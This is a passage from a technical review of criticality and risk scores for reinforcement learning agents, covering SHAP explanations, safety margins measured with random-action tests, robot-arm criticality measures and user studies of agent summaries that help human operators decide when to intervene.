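To explain why a score was high or low, Sequeira and colleagues described each time step with 529 features, such as the health of both armies, the distance to the enemy and the orders given. They trained a separate model to predict each of the 13 scores from these features. They then applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging how much the prediction changes when each input is added to different combinations of the others.

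For Value, the most influential features were the distance to the command centre, the health of both armies and whether the agent was attacking the centre. During an attack, Value rose as the agent got closer to the centre. These influences are sensible, and a developer could use them to check that the value network had not learned something absurd.

Researchers can also use SHAP to examine a single moment. In one battle, Confidence in the Banshees' orders dropped suddenly at about time step 85. The aircraft had turned away from the command centre, and the agent's ground units had begun to attack enemy Marauders. According to the researchers, the Banshees were "forced" to help the ground units instead of attacking the centre alone. The researchers found similar patterns in other moments of very low Confidence.

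The models predicted most scores well, except for Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity, which depend on earlier time steps. The researchers also trained models for Riskiness but published SHAP results only for Value and Confidence, so the two papers do not show which features of a battle raise or lower Riskiness.

The reported accuracy probably overstates how well the models would do on new battles. The researchers trained each model on a random 80% of the time steps and tested it on the other 20%, which came from the same battles. Consecutive time steps are often nearly identical, so most test steps had a close copy in the training data. Testing on battles left out of training would have been stricter. The amount of data is also unclear. The training and test sets together contain about 1.6 million time steps, but 1,000 battles with the reported average length of 160 would contain only 160,000.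 Perhaps one figure counts game steps and the other counts the agent's decisions.

Even an accurate SHAP analysis cannot show that the score it explains is right. If the agent wrongly treated a dangerous attack as routine, SHAP would list the features associated with that mistake. In the Banshee example, the researchers confirmed the explanation by watching the replay, but they had no separate standard for how dangerous the moment was. Someone who has just seen a score drop suddenly will usually find something in the replay that could explain it. A fairer check would mix such moments with ordinary ones and ask reviewers to judge how dangerous each one was without seeing the scores.

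Sequeira and colleagues suggest two ways to act on the finding. An operator could tell the ground units not to fight while aircraft are available, or a developer could change the reward and retrain the agent. They tested neither, so it is unknown whether either would have won more battles. More generally, *A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) found that researchers rarely measure whether explanations improve people's decisions.

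### Scores that fade as the agent improves

The SRI studies measured each agent after training. In *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues instead measured agents every 100 episodes while training them with deep Q-learning. They used the variance of the action values, which Spielberg and Azaria had proposed as a measure of stakes.

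Their first task was a maze in which the agent must pass through a gap between two cliffs. The gap is 0.3 units high and each step is 0.5 units long, so a step up or down inside it always ends in a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for falling and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The researchers compared two ways of reducing ε, the probability of a random action. One followed a fixed schedule, and the other reduced ε only when the average reward beat its previous best. They trained five agents each way for 2,000 episodes.

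Both groups reached about the same reward. However, the maps of one agent with the fixed schedule showed high variance in the gap early in training, but it later faded. The researchers call this "unlearning" criticality. The gap had not become any safer, and the true variance there should have grown as the agent improved, because a skilled agent has nearly the full 10 points to lose.

The researchers normalised each map separately, so the gap could fade merely because the variance rose elsewhere on the map. Their second experiment avoids this problem. They built four dangerous situations in a highway driving simulator, where the agent has to get past other cars without crashing, and tracked the average variance in each. With the fixed schedule, the variance rose for about the first 1,000 episodes and then fell in all four situations, while the agents' driving continued to improve. With the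 other schedule, it fell in only one situation, after about 1,500 episodes.

Some of the decline on the highway could be real. Action values assume that the agent follows its policy after the action, and a better driver may recover from a poor lane change that would make a worse driver crash. This explanation does not apply to the maze, where a wrong step ends the episode at once.

Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues think that agents need varied experience to keep recognising critical states, including experience of what wrong actions lead to. Their maze results only partly support this. Both groups entered the gap about 6,000 times during training, but the group with the fixed schedule chose the fatal steps, up and down, more often, so by this explanation it should have remembered the danger better. When agents try the fatal steps may matter more than how often they do, because the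 agents in that group had largely stopped trying them after 750 episodes. The researchers did not test this separately.

Whatever the cause, a developer who sets an alarm threshold for one version of an agent and then trains the agent further may get a better agent whose dangerous moments no longer reach the threshold. Good performance would hide the problem until something pushed the agent into a mistake. The SRI studies could not reveal this because they examined each agent at only one point in its training, deliberately chosen before the agent had reached its best performance.

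The highway experiment also used a more independent standard than the SRI studies, because the researchers decided which situations were dangerous before looking at the scores. But they tested only four situations, none of them harmless, so the experiment shows that the score can miss danger but not how often it would flag a harmless situation as dangerous.

### Riskiness as a control on exploration

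In *Explain to Gain*, Quintana-Amate, Stevens and colleagues (2025) extended an introspection framework like IxDRL and fed its scores back into training. They tested this on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Taxi, where it collects and delivers a passenger on a small grid. They used both on-policy learning, which relies on the agent's latest behaviour, and off-policy learning, which can reuse older experience, and report "significant improvements" in performance.

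An article published by the IET, a professional body for engineers, describes this research at Airbus. Developers normally make an agent explore a lot at first and then less and less, on a schedule fixed in advance. The Airbus team instead adjusted exploration according to the agent's current scores. In one CartPole experiment, the team trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, and used Riskiness to control the entropy coefficient α, the weight that rewards random action choices.

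Agents trained faster and more consistently with the best settings than with the fixed schedule. Other combinations of scores did not help, and the best choice depended on the task and the algorithm. Sometimes the agent reacted too quickly, which made its results more variable. The article does not give the size of the gains. The team tried several settings and highlighted the best, so part of the advantage may be due to selection. Testing the chosen settings on a new task would show how much of it remains.

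During training, the entropy coefficient rose and fell in waves across several different random starting points. The IET article interprets this as the agent exploring more when it met something surprising or risky, and less once conditions became stable.

The coefficient's waves may have a simpler explanation. PPO normally learns action probabilities and a state value function, but no action values. If the team used IxDRL's substitute formula, Riskiness would rise whenever the policy strongly preferred one action. Higher Riskiness would increase the reward for randomness, which would make the policy less decisive and lower Riskiness again. A heating system with a slow thermostat cycles in a similar way. The coefficient could therefore move in waves even if the agent never met a dangerous state, and the pattern would appear from every starting point.

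A control experiment could test this by recording the waves from one training run and imposing them on another agent, regardless of that agent's own scores. If the second agent learned just as fast, the benefit would come from varying the exploration, not from the agent's awareness of risk.

The Airbus team made agents explore more where Riskiness was high and reported faster learning. As Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues recount, Karino and colleagues had done the opposite in 2020. Karino's agents explored less in high-stakes states, where the action values varied widely, and more in the others. They learned faster than agents with the ordinary ε-greedy rule, both in Atari games and on a simulated walking robot. If both rules can speed up learning, faster learning is not evidence that a score has correctly identified danger.

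The difference between the two rules matters more outside a simulator. When a simulated pole falls over, the program restarts. A physical robot that followed the Airbus rule would act most randomly in the states with the highest estimated risk, where a wrong action could damage the robot or injure someone.

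## Experiments that replace the agent's actions to test the scores

In a simulator, researchers can measure how much wrong actions reduce an agent's return. They interrupt the agent at a chosen moment, replace its actions with random ones for a few steps, let it resume its own policy, and compare the return with that of an undisturbed run. If a score identifies the moments when the choice of action matters, random actions should reduce the return more where the score is high than where it is low.

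### Tests that altered only the high-scoring moments

Early tests checked only half of this prediction. Researchers took the moments with the highest scores in an episode and replaced the agent's actions there with random ones or the worst ones they could find. The more reward the agent lost, the better they judged the score to be. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this procedure is liable to miss dangerous moments with low scores.

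Suppose the delivery robot passes ten corners beside the canal, and a score flags only three of them. A test of the three highest-scoring moments finds a large loss at each, as it would for a score that flagged all ten. But an operator relying on the first score would get no warning at the other seven corners.

One such test evaluated EDGE, a method that trains a separate model to predict an episode's total reward and then examines which time steps influenced the prediction most (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024, *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*). The test replaces the agent's actions at the top-ranked steps with random ones, which takes much less computation than earlier tests that tampered with the agent's observations. But it doesn't replace actions at low-ranked steps, and it tries each set of replacements only once, so a lucky random action can make a dangerous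 moment look harmless.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, turned the test around. They train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether to keep the agent's action or replace it with a different, random one. The mask has to replace as many actions as it can while keeping

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

small, where η is the expected total reward. The steps that it leaves alone are the critical ones. In Pong, a simple video version of table tennis, random moves do little harm while the ball is travelling towards the opponent, but they can lose the point when the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle.

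Unlike the top-ranked tests, this method penalises missed dangers, because replacing an action at a dangerous moment lowers the total reward. It also needs access only to the agent's observations and actions, not to its values or networks. Cheng and colleagues report that it identified critical steps more faithfully than earlier methods, including EDGE, in tasks ranging from Pong to StarCraft II.

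However, the mask is judged only on total reward, in which gains and losses can cancel. If a random action gains 5 at a step where the agent usually errs and loses 5 at another step, the mask can replace both actions without changing the total, so both steps are wrongly scored as unimportant. The mask also outputs a probability, which doesn't tell an operator how much reward depends on a step.

### True criticality and how to simulate it

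Grushin and colleagues, from the research company Galois, the University of Colorado Boulder and the Air Force Research Laboratory, wanted a reference value for every moment, whatever its score. They define the true criticality of time t for n random actions as

c(t,n) = E[G if the agent follows its policy] − E[G if its next n actions are random]

where G is the discounted return from time t, and the agent goes back to its policy after the n random actions. At the corner with one right turning (8, −10, −10), a robot that always turns correctly expects 8, while a random turn brings −4 on average. The true criticality for one random action is therefore 12, the same as the best-minus-average gap. The difference is that a simulator measures this figure, whereas the gap relies on the agent's own estimates.

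The replacement action is uniformly random because the agent may be unaware of its own failings. If the replacement were instead the action the agent considers worst, an agent with poor judgement might choose a harmless one, and the test would miss the danger.

They also rejected the variance of the return, using an example with 21 actions. If the agent's choice returns 100 and each of the other 20 actions returns −100, a random action loses about 190 on average compared with the agent's choice, and the variance is about 1,814. If the actions instead return −100, −90 and so on up to 100, a random action loses only 100 on average, but the variance is about 3,667. The variance therefore ranks the two situations in the wrong order for measuring how much return is lost by departing from the policy.

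To estimate true criticality, the program saves the state of the game at time t and runs the agent from there for h steps, adding up the discounted rewards to get the return. It then restores the saved state N times. Each time, it takes n new random actions, lets the policy finish the h steps, and records the return. The estimate is the return from the first run minus the average return from the N runs with random actions.

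The procedure is simplest when the environment is deterministic and the program can reload a saved state. If chance affects the outcomes, the program must also average the undisturbed return over many runs. If the program cannot reload a state but the environment is deterministic, it can replay the episode from the start. If neither condition holds, as on a real street, the method cannot estimate true criticality.

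Stopping after h steps causes what Grushin and colleagues call horizon error. If changes in reward are equally likely at any time, the program misses a share γʰ of the loss on average. With γ = 0.99, keeping this share below 1% takes 459 steps. Late consequences hardly count anyway, because discounting reduces a loss of 10 after 500 steps to 0.07.

Sampling error arises because the program can try only some of the possible random sequences. With 95% confidence, it is at most

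t × s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the losses in the trials and t is a constant close to 2. The program runs at least ten trials and stops when this bound falls to 0.2. If s is 1, it needs about 100 trials, and if s is 3, about 870.

The stopping rule assumes that the losses follow a normal distribution, and it can fail badly when disasters are rare. Suppose the robot has ten turnings, only one of which leads into the canal, and the average loss from a random action is again 1.8. There is a 35% chance that ten random trials all miss the canal. The losses are then all zero, so s is zero, and the program stops and records a dangerous corner as perfectly safe. A larger minimum number of trials would reduce this risk but take more computation.

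### From a cheap score to a safety margin

Simulating the future is far too slow to use in an alarm. Grushin and colleagues needed about a week on one computer to collect the data for four agents. During operation, they instead use a proxy criticality, a score that the program can compute almost instantly from the agent's networks.

They used the gap between the highest and lowest action values for APE-X, a form of deep Q-learning, and the gap between the highest and lowest log probabilities for A3C, which learns action probabilities. Apart from the factor α, the log-probability gap is the simple fix described above for IxDRL's substitute for Riskiness.

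To find out how much true criticality goes with each value of the proxy, the researchers then ran 1,000 episodes for each agent and picked one moment from each episode. They recorded the moment's proxy score and its true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. In half of the episodes, the program picked the moment at random, which gave it a chance of finding dangerous moments with low scores. High scores are rare, so in the other half it picked the moment whose score was furthest from any it had already collected.

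They then dropped the 5% of data points with the highest proxy scores, which were too sparse to be reliable, and smoothed the rest into a continuous distribution. For each proxy score and each n, they took the 95th percentile of true criticality, a bound that 95% of comparable moments do not exceed. Where this bound fell as the proxy score rose, they held it at its previous level. The safety margin is the largest tested n for which this bound and those for all smaller tested n stay within the operator's tolerance ζ.

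The figures in this table are invented to show how an operator would use the result for a delivery robot with ζ = 1.

| Proxy score | Bound, 1 random action | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.0 | 0 |

As the robot approaches a corner, its proxy score rises from 2 to 12 and its margin falls from 4 actions to 0. An operator who could accept a loss of 2 units of reward would get margins of 8, 4 and 2 actions from the same bounds. The margin is easier to interpret than the score alone because it is a number of actions, and the loss the operator will tolerate is in units of reward.

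The table has no bounds for 3, 5, 6 or 7 random actions, so a margin of 4 might really be 7. Understating the margin this way is the safer error. The calculation could also overstate the margin if three random actions do more harm than four, because it would skip the dangerous case.

True criticality is an average over many random sequences, so the bound limits the average loss at 95% of comparable moments, not the loss from any one sequence. The 95% is easy to misread because Grushin and colleagues describe the margin as the number of random actions for which the loss of performance will stay within the tolerance "with high confidence". At the corner with ten turnings, a random action loses 1.8 on average. With a tolerance of 2, the robot could have a margin of 1 there, although a single random action has a 10% chance of losing 18.

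### Results in Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues trained an APE-X agent and an A3C agent for each of two Atari games, Pong and Beamrider. The Pong agents won by 20 to 21 points out of a possible 21. In Beamrider, where the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemies, the agents scored about 7,000 points, an intermediate level.

The researchers computed the bounds from 760 data points per agent and tested them on another 200. The percentile error is 0.95 minus the share of test points that fell within the bound. Across all agents and values of n, it ranged from −0.050 to 0.020, so between 93% and 100% of the test points were within the bound. With 200 points, chance alone would produce an error of 0.02 quite often. The negative errors mean that some bounds were wider than necessary.

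The bounds may be less accurate at a particular proxy score than overall, because few data points lie close to any one score. The researchers estimate that the error at a single score could be as much as 0.08 to 0.10, though they call this calculation very rough. A bound meant to cover 95% of moments might then cover only 85%.

The bounds can be accurate even if the proxy is useless. If the proxy were a random number, the 95th percentile of true criticality would be about the same for every score, and about 95% of test points would still fall within it. The margin would be equally small in safe and dangerous moments. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of this problem, in which many dangerous moments have low proxy scores and the margins become too small in relatively safe situations.

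For the A3C agent in Beamrider, the proxy score was related to true criticality, but the relationship was noisy. A single random action had very little effect unless the proxy score was above 5, while 16 random actions caused a noticeable loss even at a score of 1. Many moments with high scores had a true criticality of about zero. In Pong, the A3C agent's network seemed to underestimate the importance of situations with scores between 4 and 8, although the agent almost never lost a game.

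In Pong, the APE-X agent often lost more points after 16 random actions than after 32. It sometimes remained "confused" after the random actions had ended and lost a second point, and in some cases this was more likely after 16 than after 32. For this agent, a short malfunction can therefore be more harmful than a long one, which an operator might not expect.

The most relevant test for an operator is whether margins shrink before the agent loses. The researchers computed the margins in 100 episodes of Beamrider, at one, two and four steps before the agent's ship was destroyed.

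| Agent | Tolerance | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Average of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 ± 0.50 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.82 ± 0.38 | 3.09 ± 2.68 |
| A3C | 1.0 | 2.48 ± 1.75 | 4.00 ± 0.00 | 3.42 ± 2.66 | 9.20 ± 5.24 |
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.50 ± 0.87 | 0.99 ± 0.73 | 0.97 ± 0.86 |
| APE-X | 1.0 | 2.00 ± 0.00 | 2.50 ± 0.87 | 4.50 ± 2.23 | 4.72 ± 2.50 |

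The A3C agent's margins were clearly lower before a loss. At a tolerance of 1.0, the margin was 2.48 one step before a loss, compared with 9.20 on average, and it was already low four steps before. The APE-X agent's margins were about the same four steps before a loss as at any other time, and fell only in the last two steps.

Several of the standard deviations are exactly zero, so all 100 episodes had the same margin at that point. Some ties are expected because margins could take only seven values in this experiment (0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32), but 100 identical results suggest that many episodes ended in much the same way. Beamrider is deterministic, so there may have been far fewer than 100 independent losses, as with the identical Breakout runs.

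When collecting the 1,000 moments used to calculate these margins, the researchers left out the last 32 steps of every episode, presumably to leave room for 32 random actions. The margins just before a final loss are therefore based entirely on other moments with similar proxy scores.

### What 47% means for an operator

At the step just before the ship was destroyed, the proxy score was among the highest 5% of all scores in 47% of cases for the A3C agent and 22% for the APE-X agent. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising just 5% of the A3C agent's decisions "could potentially prevent almost half of agent losses".

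An operator also needs to know how many flags are false alarms. Suppose an agent has one loss per 1,000 decisions. Flagging the top 5% of those decisions gives 50 flags and catches 47% of losses on average, so about one flag in 106 comes just before a loss. For the APE-X agent, whose flags catch 22% of losses, it is about one in 227.

This is still much better than flagging decisions at random, where one flag in 1,000 would come just before a loss. But an agent that fails less often gives the operator more false alarms for each real one. If it has one loss per 5,000 decisions, only about one flag in 530 comes just before a loss.

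Flags often come in clusters, which would reduce the number of times the operator has to respond. If the 50 flags came in five runs of ten consecutive steps, the operator would respond five times per 1,000 decisions, and about one response in 11 would coincide with a loss. The published results do not show how the flags were grouped.

A flag one step before a loss may also come too late. Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and researchers commonly let each decision last for four frames, so one step takes about 0.07 seconds. A person needs roughly four steps, or 0.27 seconds, to react to a simple signal. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) raises the same problem for robots, where a late intervention may rescue an object without preventing a dangerous contact, and recommends reporting how quickly the supervisor can act.

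Nobody took over from the agent in the Beamrider experiment, so the 47% is the share of losses that a flag would have preceded. An operator acting at the flagged step could probably have prevented fewer, because in some cases it may already have been too late to save the ship. The researchers could have tested this in the same simulator by going back to each flagged moment before a loss and checking whether any action would have saved the ship.

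### When the agent's own action is the mistake

True criticality compares random actions with the agent's own. This works well when the agent is choosing correctly, but fails when the agent is about to make a mistake, which is when an operator is most needed.

At the street corner, one turn delivers the parcel (8) and the other ends in the canal (−10), so a random turn is worth −1 on average. For a robot that always turns correctly, the true criticality for one random action is 8 − (−1) = 9. For a robot that has wrongly learned to drive into the canal, it is −10 − (−1) = −9, because a random action would save it half the time. The second robot is in much greater danger, yet by this measure it can tolerate a random action, whatever tolerance the operator sets.

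Grushin and colleagues recognise this problem but argue that the proxy will usually be high even where true criticality is low, because the agent has learned its values and probabilities from many similar situations. In most of those, it acted well and a wrong action would have been harmful, so its network has learned to rate them as critical. When the agent then chooses wrongly in a new situation of the same kind, the proxy should still be high. They cite the small margins before losses in Beamrider as evidence.

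This argument is reasonable for dangers that the agent recognises. An agent that has dodged enemy fire thousands of times has probably learned that the choice of direction matters, even if it sometimes picks the wrong one. The argument fails for dangers that the agent has never learned about, because its proxy score will be low for those too.

In Beamrider, the top 5% of proxy scores missed 53% of the A3C agent's losses and 78% of the APE-X agent's. The agent may not have recognised the danger in some of these cases, and may have made the fatal mistake many steps earlier in others. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

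The reply also means that the alarm can detect the agent's own mistakes only because the proxy disagrees with true criticality at those moments. The researchers suggest, among other future work, training a new proxy on a large set of true criticalities. A perfect version of that proxy would be negative just before the second robot drove into the canal, so making the proxy match true criticality more closely could make the alarm worse for the operator.

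Another option is to measure the loss from the best possible policy instead of the agent's own. Both robots would then score 9 at the corner. Grushin and colleagues considered this definition but rejected it because finding the best policy may be intractable. They list a better definition as future work.

### Newer tests on robot arms

The closest thing to a replication comes from research on robots that handle objects. *DiVeR* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, such a model can propose several candidate movements. The researchers took 500 random states from a simulated kitchen, returned the simulator to each state, tried each candidate in turn, and let the model finish the task. This gave them an estimate of the probability of success after each candidate. They defined the criticality of a state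 as

max Q(s,aₖ) − (1/K) Σ Q(s,aₖ)

where Q is the probability of success and K is the number of candidates. For example, if three candidates succeed with probabilities 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, the criticality is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

This is Huang and colleagues' best-minus-average formula, but with measured outcomes instead of the agent's estimates. It does not depend on which candidate the robot carries out, so it stays high when the robot is about to choose a bad one. It still fails if the robot generates no better candidate, so a robot whose candidates all lead into the canal would get a criticality of zero.

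The score that took little compute in this experiment was the spread of the candidates in the model's internal representation. Its rank correlation with the measured criticality was 0.493, which is too strong to be due to chance but leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ranks unexplained. An operator who used the score to choose which moments to watch would miss many important ones.

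The measured criticality is not exact either, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to be too high. If 32 candidates all succeeded half of the time and the researchers ran each one ten times, the best candidate's measured success rate would be about 0.3 above the average. This error disappears in states where success or failure is certain, so it could distort the ranking of the states.

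The result is also the opposite of what IxDRL's substitute for Riskiness would suggest. The substitute is high when the policy strongly prefers one action, whereas this score is high when the candidates differ widely. Both can be right, because the spread of the candidates is useful for choosing among the agent's proposed actions, while the substitute is closer to a warning about malfunctions. If a robot proposes 32 nearly identical movements to place a cup on a shelf, it hardly matters which of them it chooses, but a random movement could break the cup.

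*DiVeR* then replaces the robot's action with a better one, which is closer to what an operator would do. The researchers trained a small network to pick the most promising of 16 candidate actions, giving more weight in training to states with a high score. In the simulated kitchen, one of the models completed 43.1% of tasks with a single candidate and 44.1% with a random choice among the 16. The new network raised this to 50.6% when all states had equal weight in training and to 54.7% when high-scoring states had more weight.

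On a real robot arm, the extra weight raised the success rate from 65.6% to 71.9%, or six more successes in 96 trials. These results suggest that the score contains useful information about where choices matter. But the network chose the action at every step, so the results do not show how much an operator could gain by stepping in only at flagged moments.

Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, argue that random actions are the wrong test for a robot that imitates human demonstrations. Such a robot is unlikely to swing its arm in a random direction, but it may easily miss its target by a few millimetres. Their score, SCRIM, measures the harm from the worst small error:

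C(s) = max Q̄(s, a + δ) − Q̄(s, a)

Here a is the demonstrator's action, δ is an error that must stay within a fixed limit, and Q̄ is a learned value that rises with the likelihood of failure. An adversary, a second agent trained to make the robot fail, searches for the worst error by adding small disturbances to the robot's movements.

This avoids the objection to worst-case actions that Grushin and colleagues raised, because the adversary learns from actual failures and does not rely on the robot's estimate of which action is worst. Measuring from the demonstrator's action also deals with the problem of the agent's own mistakes, at least in the recorded demonstrations. During operation, however, there is no demonstrator, so the score would have to start from the robot's own action, which may already be wrong.

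In a demonstration of hammering a nail, SCRIM was highest as the gripper lined up with the handle, just before it grasped the hammer. The best-minus-average gap and the variance of the action values missed this phase and peaked when objects were in contact. A high score there is plausible because a slight misalignment can ruin the grasp, but a single example chosen by the researchers is weak evidence.

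They also compared the scores more broadly by training robots to imitate demonstrations in four simulated tasks. They used each score to decide which moments should count most in training, then ran each robot 100 times per task.

| Score used to weight the training | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (all moments equal) | 48.5% |
| Best-minus-average gap | 46.0% |
| Variance of action values | 49.2% |
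| SCRIM | 61.5% |

The two value-based scores made little difference on average, while SCRIM raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. SCRIM did not help with inserting a peg into a hole, where the success rate was 25% with it and 26% without it. Ciftci and colleagues suggest that weighting helps only if the robot's errors are larger in critical states, because otherwise there is little to correct in those states.

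Whether flags can help an operator depends partly on how accurate the robot is in its critical states. In the cube-stacking task, the ordinary robot made larger errors in the states that SCRIM rated as critical, so flags would have marked moments when it was both vulnerable and inaccurate. If a robot is already accurate in its critical states, as may have been the case with the peg, a flag still marks a moment when an error would be harmful, but the operator will rarely find anything to correct.

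SCRIM also has a practical drawback, because the adversary learns by making the robot fail. On a real arm, this took 50 attempts at stacking cubes and 150 at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. A dropped cube does no harm, but collecting such data with a loaded truck on a public road would be too dangerous. Ciftci and colleagues suggest using simulations or records of past failures instead, though the score would then be only as reliable as the simulation or the records.

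## Studies of people who are shown an agent's risky moments

A score can correctly identify an agent's risky moments without helping the people who are shown them. Whether people benefit depends on what they have to do, and researchers have tested three tasks: choosing between agents after watching recordings, predicting what an agent will do or what it is trying to achieve, and deciding when to take control from it. Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. A supervisor might correctly choose the better of two delivery robots from a few clips but not know which way it will turn at the next corner. Or she might know exactly where it goes wrong but take control too late.

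### Choosing the better agent

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, tested the gap between the best and worst action values, which is also IxDRL's preferred form of Riskiness. Their program ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man with a trained agent and kept the five moments with the largest gaps. It showed each moment in a clip of 40 time steps, mostly from before the moment, so viewers could see how the agent reached it.

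The researchers trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice. For comparison, they also judged the agents from five random clips and from the first five clips of play.

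People chose the better agent more often with the high-gap clips. The odds of a correct choice were 12.1 times as high as with the opening clips and 2.4 times as high as with the random clips. The first ratio would raise a 50% success rate to 92%, and the second would raise it to 70%.

The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weaker agents were hard to tell apart with any clips, while the weakest and strongest were easy to tell apart even with random ones. When the results were pooled with those from a second experiment with 48 people, the advantage was significant in all three comparisons.

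The opening clips were particularly misleading when people compared the weakest agent with the strongest. Amir and Amir think this happened because the strongest agent took more chances early in the game. One participant expected the strongest agent's game to end first because of its "risky turns". The opening clips did not show that this agent could escape from ghosts, eat a power pellet and then eat the ghosts. People can mistake a skilled agent for a reckless one if they see it take a risk but don't see what it gains.

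The five largest gaps may all come from the same kind of danger, so the second experiment included a version that compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces the old moment only if the new one has a larger gap. For the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games, this version raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2. Participants often mentioned a clip in which the weaker agent got caught. An operator who reviews only an agent's highest Riskiness scores could similarly see five moments from the same corner and miss a different danger.

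These experiments are the most direct evidence that value-based Riskiness can help people, but they compared it only with random and opening clips. Another formula, such as the best value minus the average, might have worked as well or better. Pac-Man has at most four moves. Amir and Amir warn that the gap between the best and worst values may be unsuitable when an agent has many actions, because the agent would never consider the worst of them. They add that a poor agent may not recognise the moments that people consider important, so its summary would leave them out.

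Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, argue that separate summaries are of limited use for comparing agents, and propose showing people situations where two agents disagree. If one robot's clips show the canal and the other's show the railway, a viewer cannot compare how the two robots handle either one. Researchers have still kept using the 2018 method. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tested it against summaries sampled evenly from the agent's play, and the user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025) used it as the baseline for a newer method.

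### Seeing an agent's strengths and limits

In their 2020 paper, Sequeira and Gervasio asked the more detailed question of whether clips help people see what an agent is good and bad at. They used Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road without being hit by a car and then cross a river by jumping on logs. They trained three agents, two of them with deliberate flaws, and tested each in 2,000 games.

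| Agent | Deliberate flaw | Average level reached | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the move limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | None | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | Sees cars from too far away and becomes overcautious | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | Loses 10,000 points for dying in the river, instead of 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

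Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. They called the agents "players" so that participants would think the agents were human. Each participant saw six of eleven kinds of summary, each showing all three agents side by side. Most summaries had four clips of about five seconds each. The clips showed moments when the agent's choice of action was certain or uncertain, situations that were frequent or rare, or states with a higher or lower value than any that could follow. Other summaries mixed these kinds, and one showed a single longer sequence from a low-value state to a high-value one.

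Participants said where each agent spent its time and where it needed practice. The researchers compared these answers with the agents' records, using a measure that is 0 if the two distributions match and 1 if they are completely different. The table gives some of the results.

| Clips shown | Time, Optimized | Time, High-vision | Practice, Optimized | Practice, High-vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
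| Certain choices | 0.18 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| Uncertain choices | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Low-value states | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Rare situations | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Frequent and rare situations | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| One of each kind | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| One long sequence | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

Clips of choices the agent was uncertain about led people to judge the High-vision agent accurately but underestimate the Optimized agent. Clips of choices it was certain about had the opposite effect. An operator who sees only the moments when an agent is undecided may therefore judge a good agent too harshly. Mixing frequent and rare situations worked fairly well for both agents. Showing one clip of each kind did not, perhaps because half of the clips showed the agent in rare or difficult situations, and it also left people the least confident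 in their answers.

The study concluded that no kind of summary conveyed the Fear-water agent's problem, but its scoring could hardly have shown otherwise. The answer scored as correct for where an agent needed practice was the region where it lost the most lives, not counting those lost to the move limit. The Fear-water agent never entered the river, so it never died there, and a participant who correctly said that it needed practice there got a worse score.

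A similar fault affected the scoring of two other questions, which asked whether the player could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The researchers modelled both the answers and the agents' results as bell curves and measured the distance between them. The Fear-water agent lost all three lives on level 1 in every game, so its curve had no width. No realistic set of answers could have matched that curve, and the distance was 0.98 or 0.99 for every kind of summary.

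In this study, only the uncertain moments correspond to riskiness or stochasticity. They reflect action stochasticity, which the researchers measured with the same evenness index as IxDRL's Confidence. They calculated the index from the agent's actions in both training and testing, so a high score may partly reflect deliberate exploration early in training. They did not test the gap between action values or the forerunner of IxDRL's Stochasticity score with participants.

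### Predicting what an agent will do

A person supervising an agent also needs some idea of what it will do next. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, complain that researchers too often ask participants whether they understand an explanation instead of testing what they can do with it. They propose asking people to predict the agent's next actions, its overall goal or its next sub-goal, or to say what change in the situation would make it act differently. They suggest measuring teamwork between people and agents by how much of the task gets done and how often the partners get in each other's way. They count oversight as a form of teamwork, but none of their measures records whether a person took control early enough.

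*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 100 people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. Each agent was trained to play Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

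| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation from its training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Text describing its next action | 28.7% |
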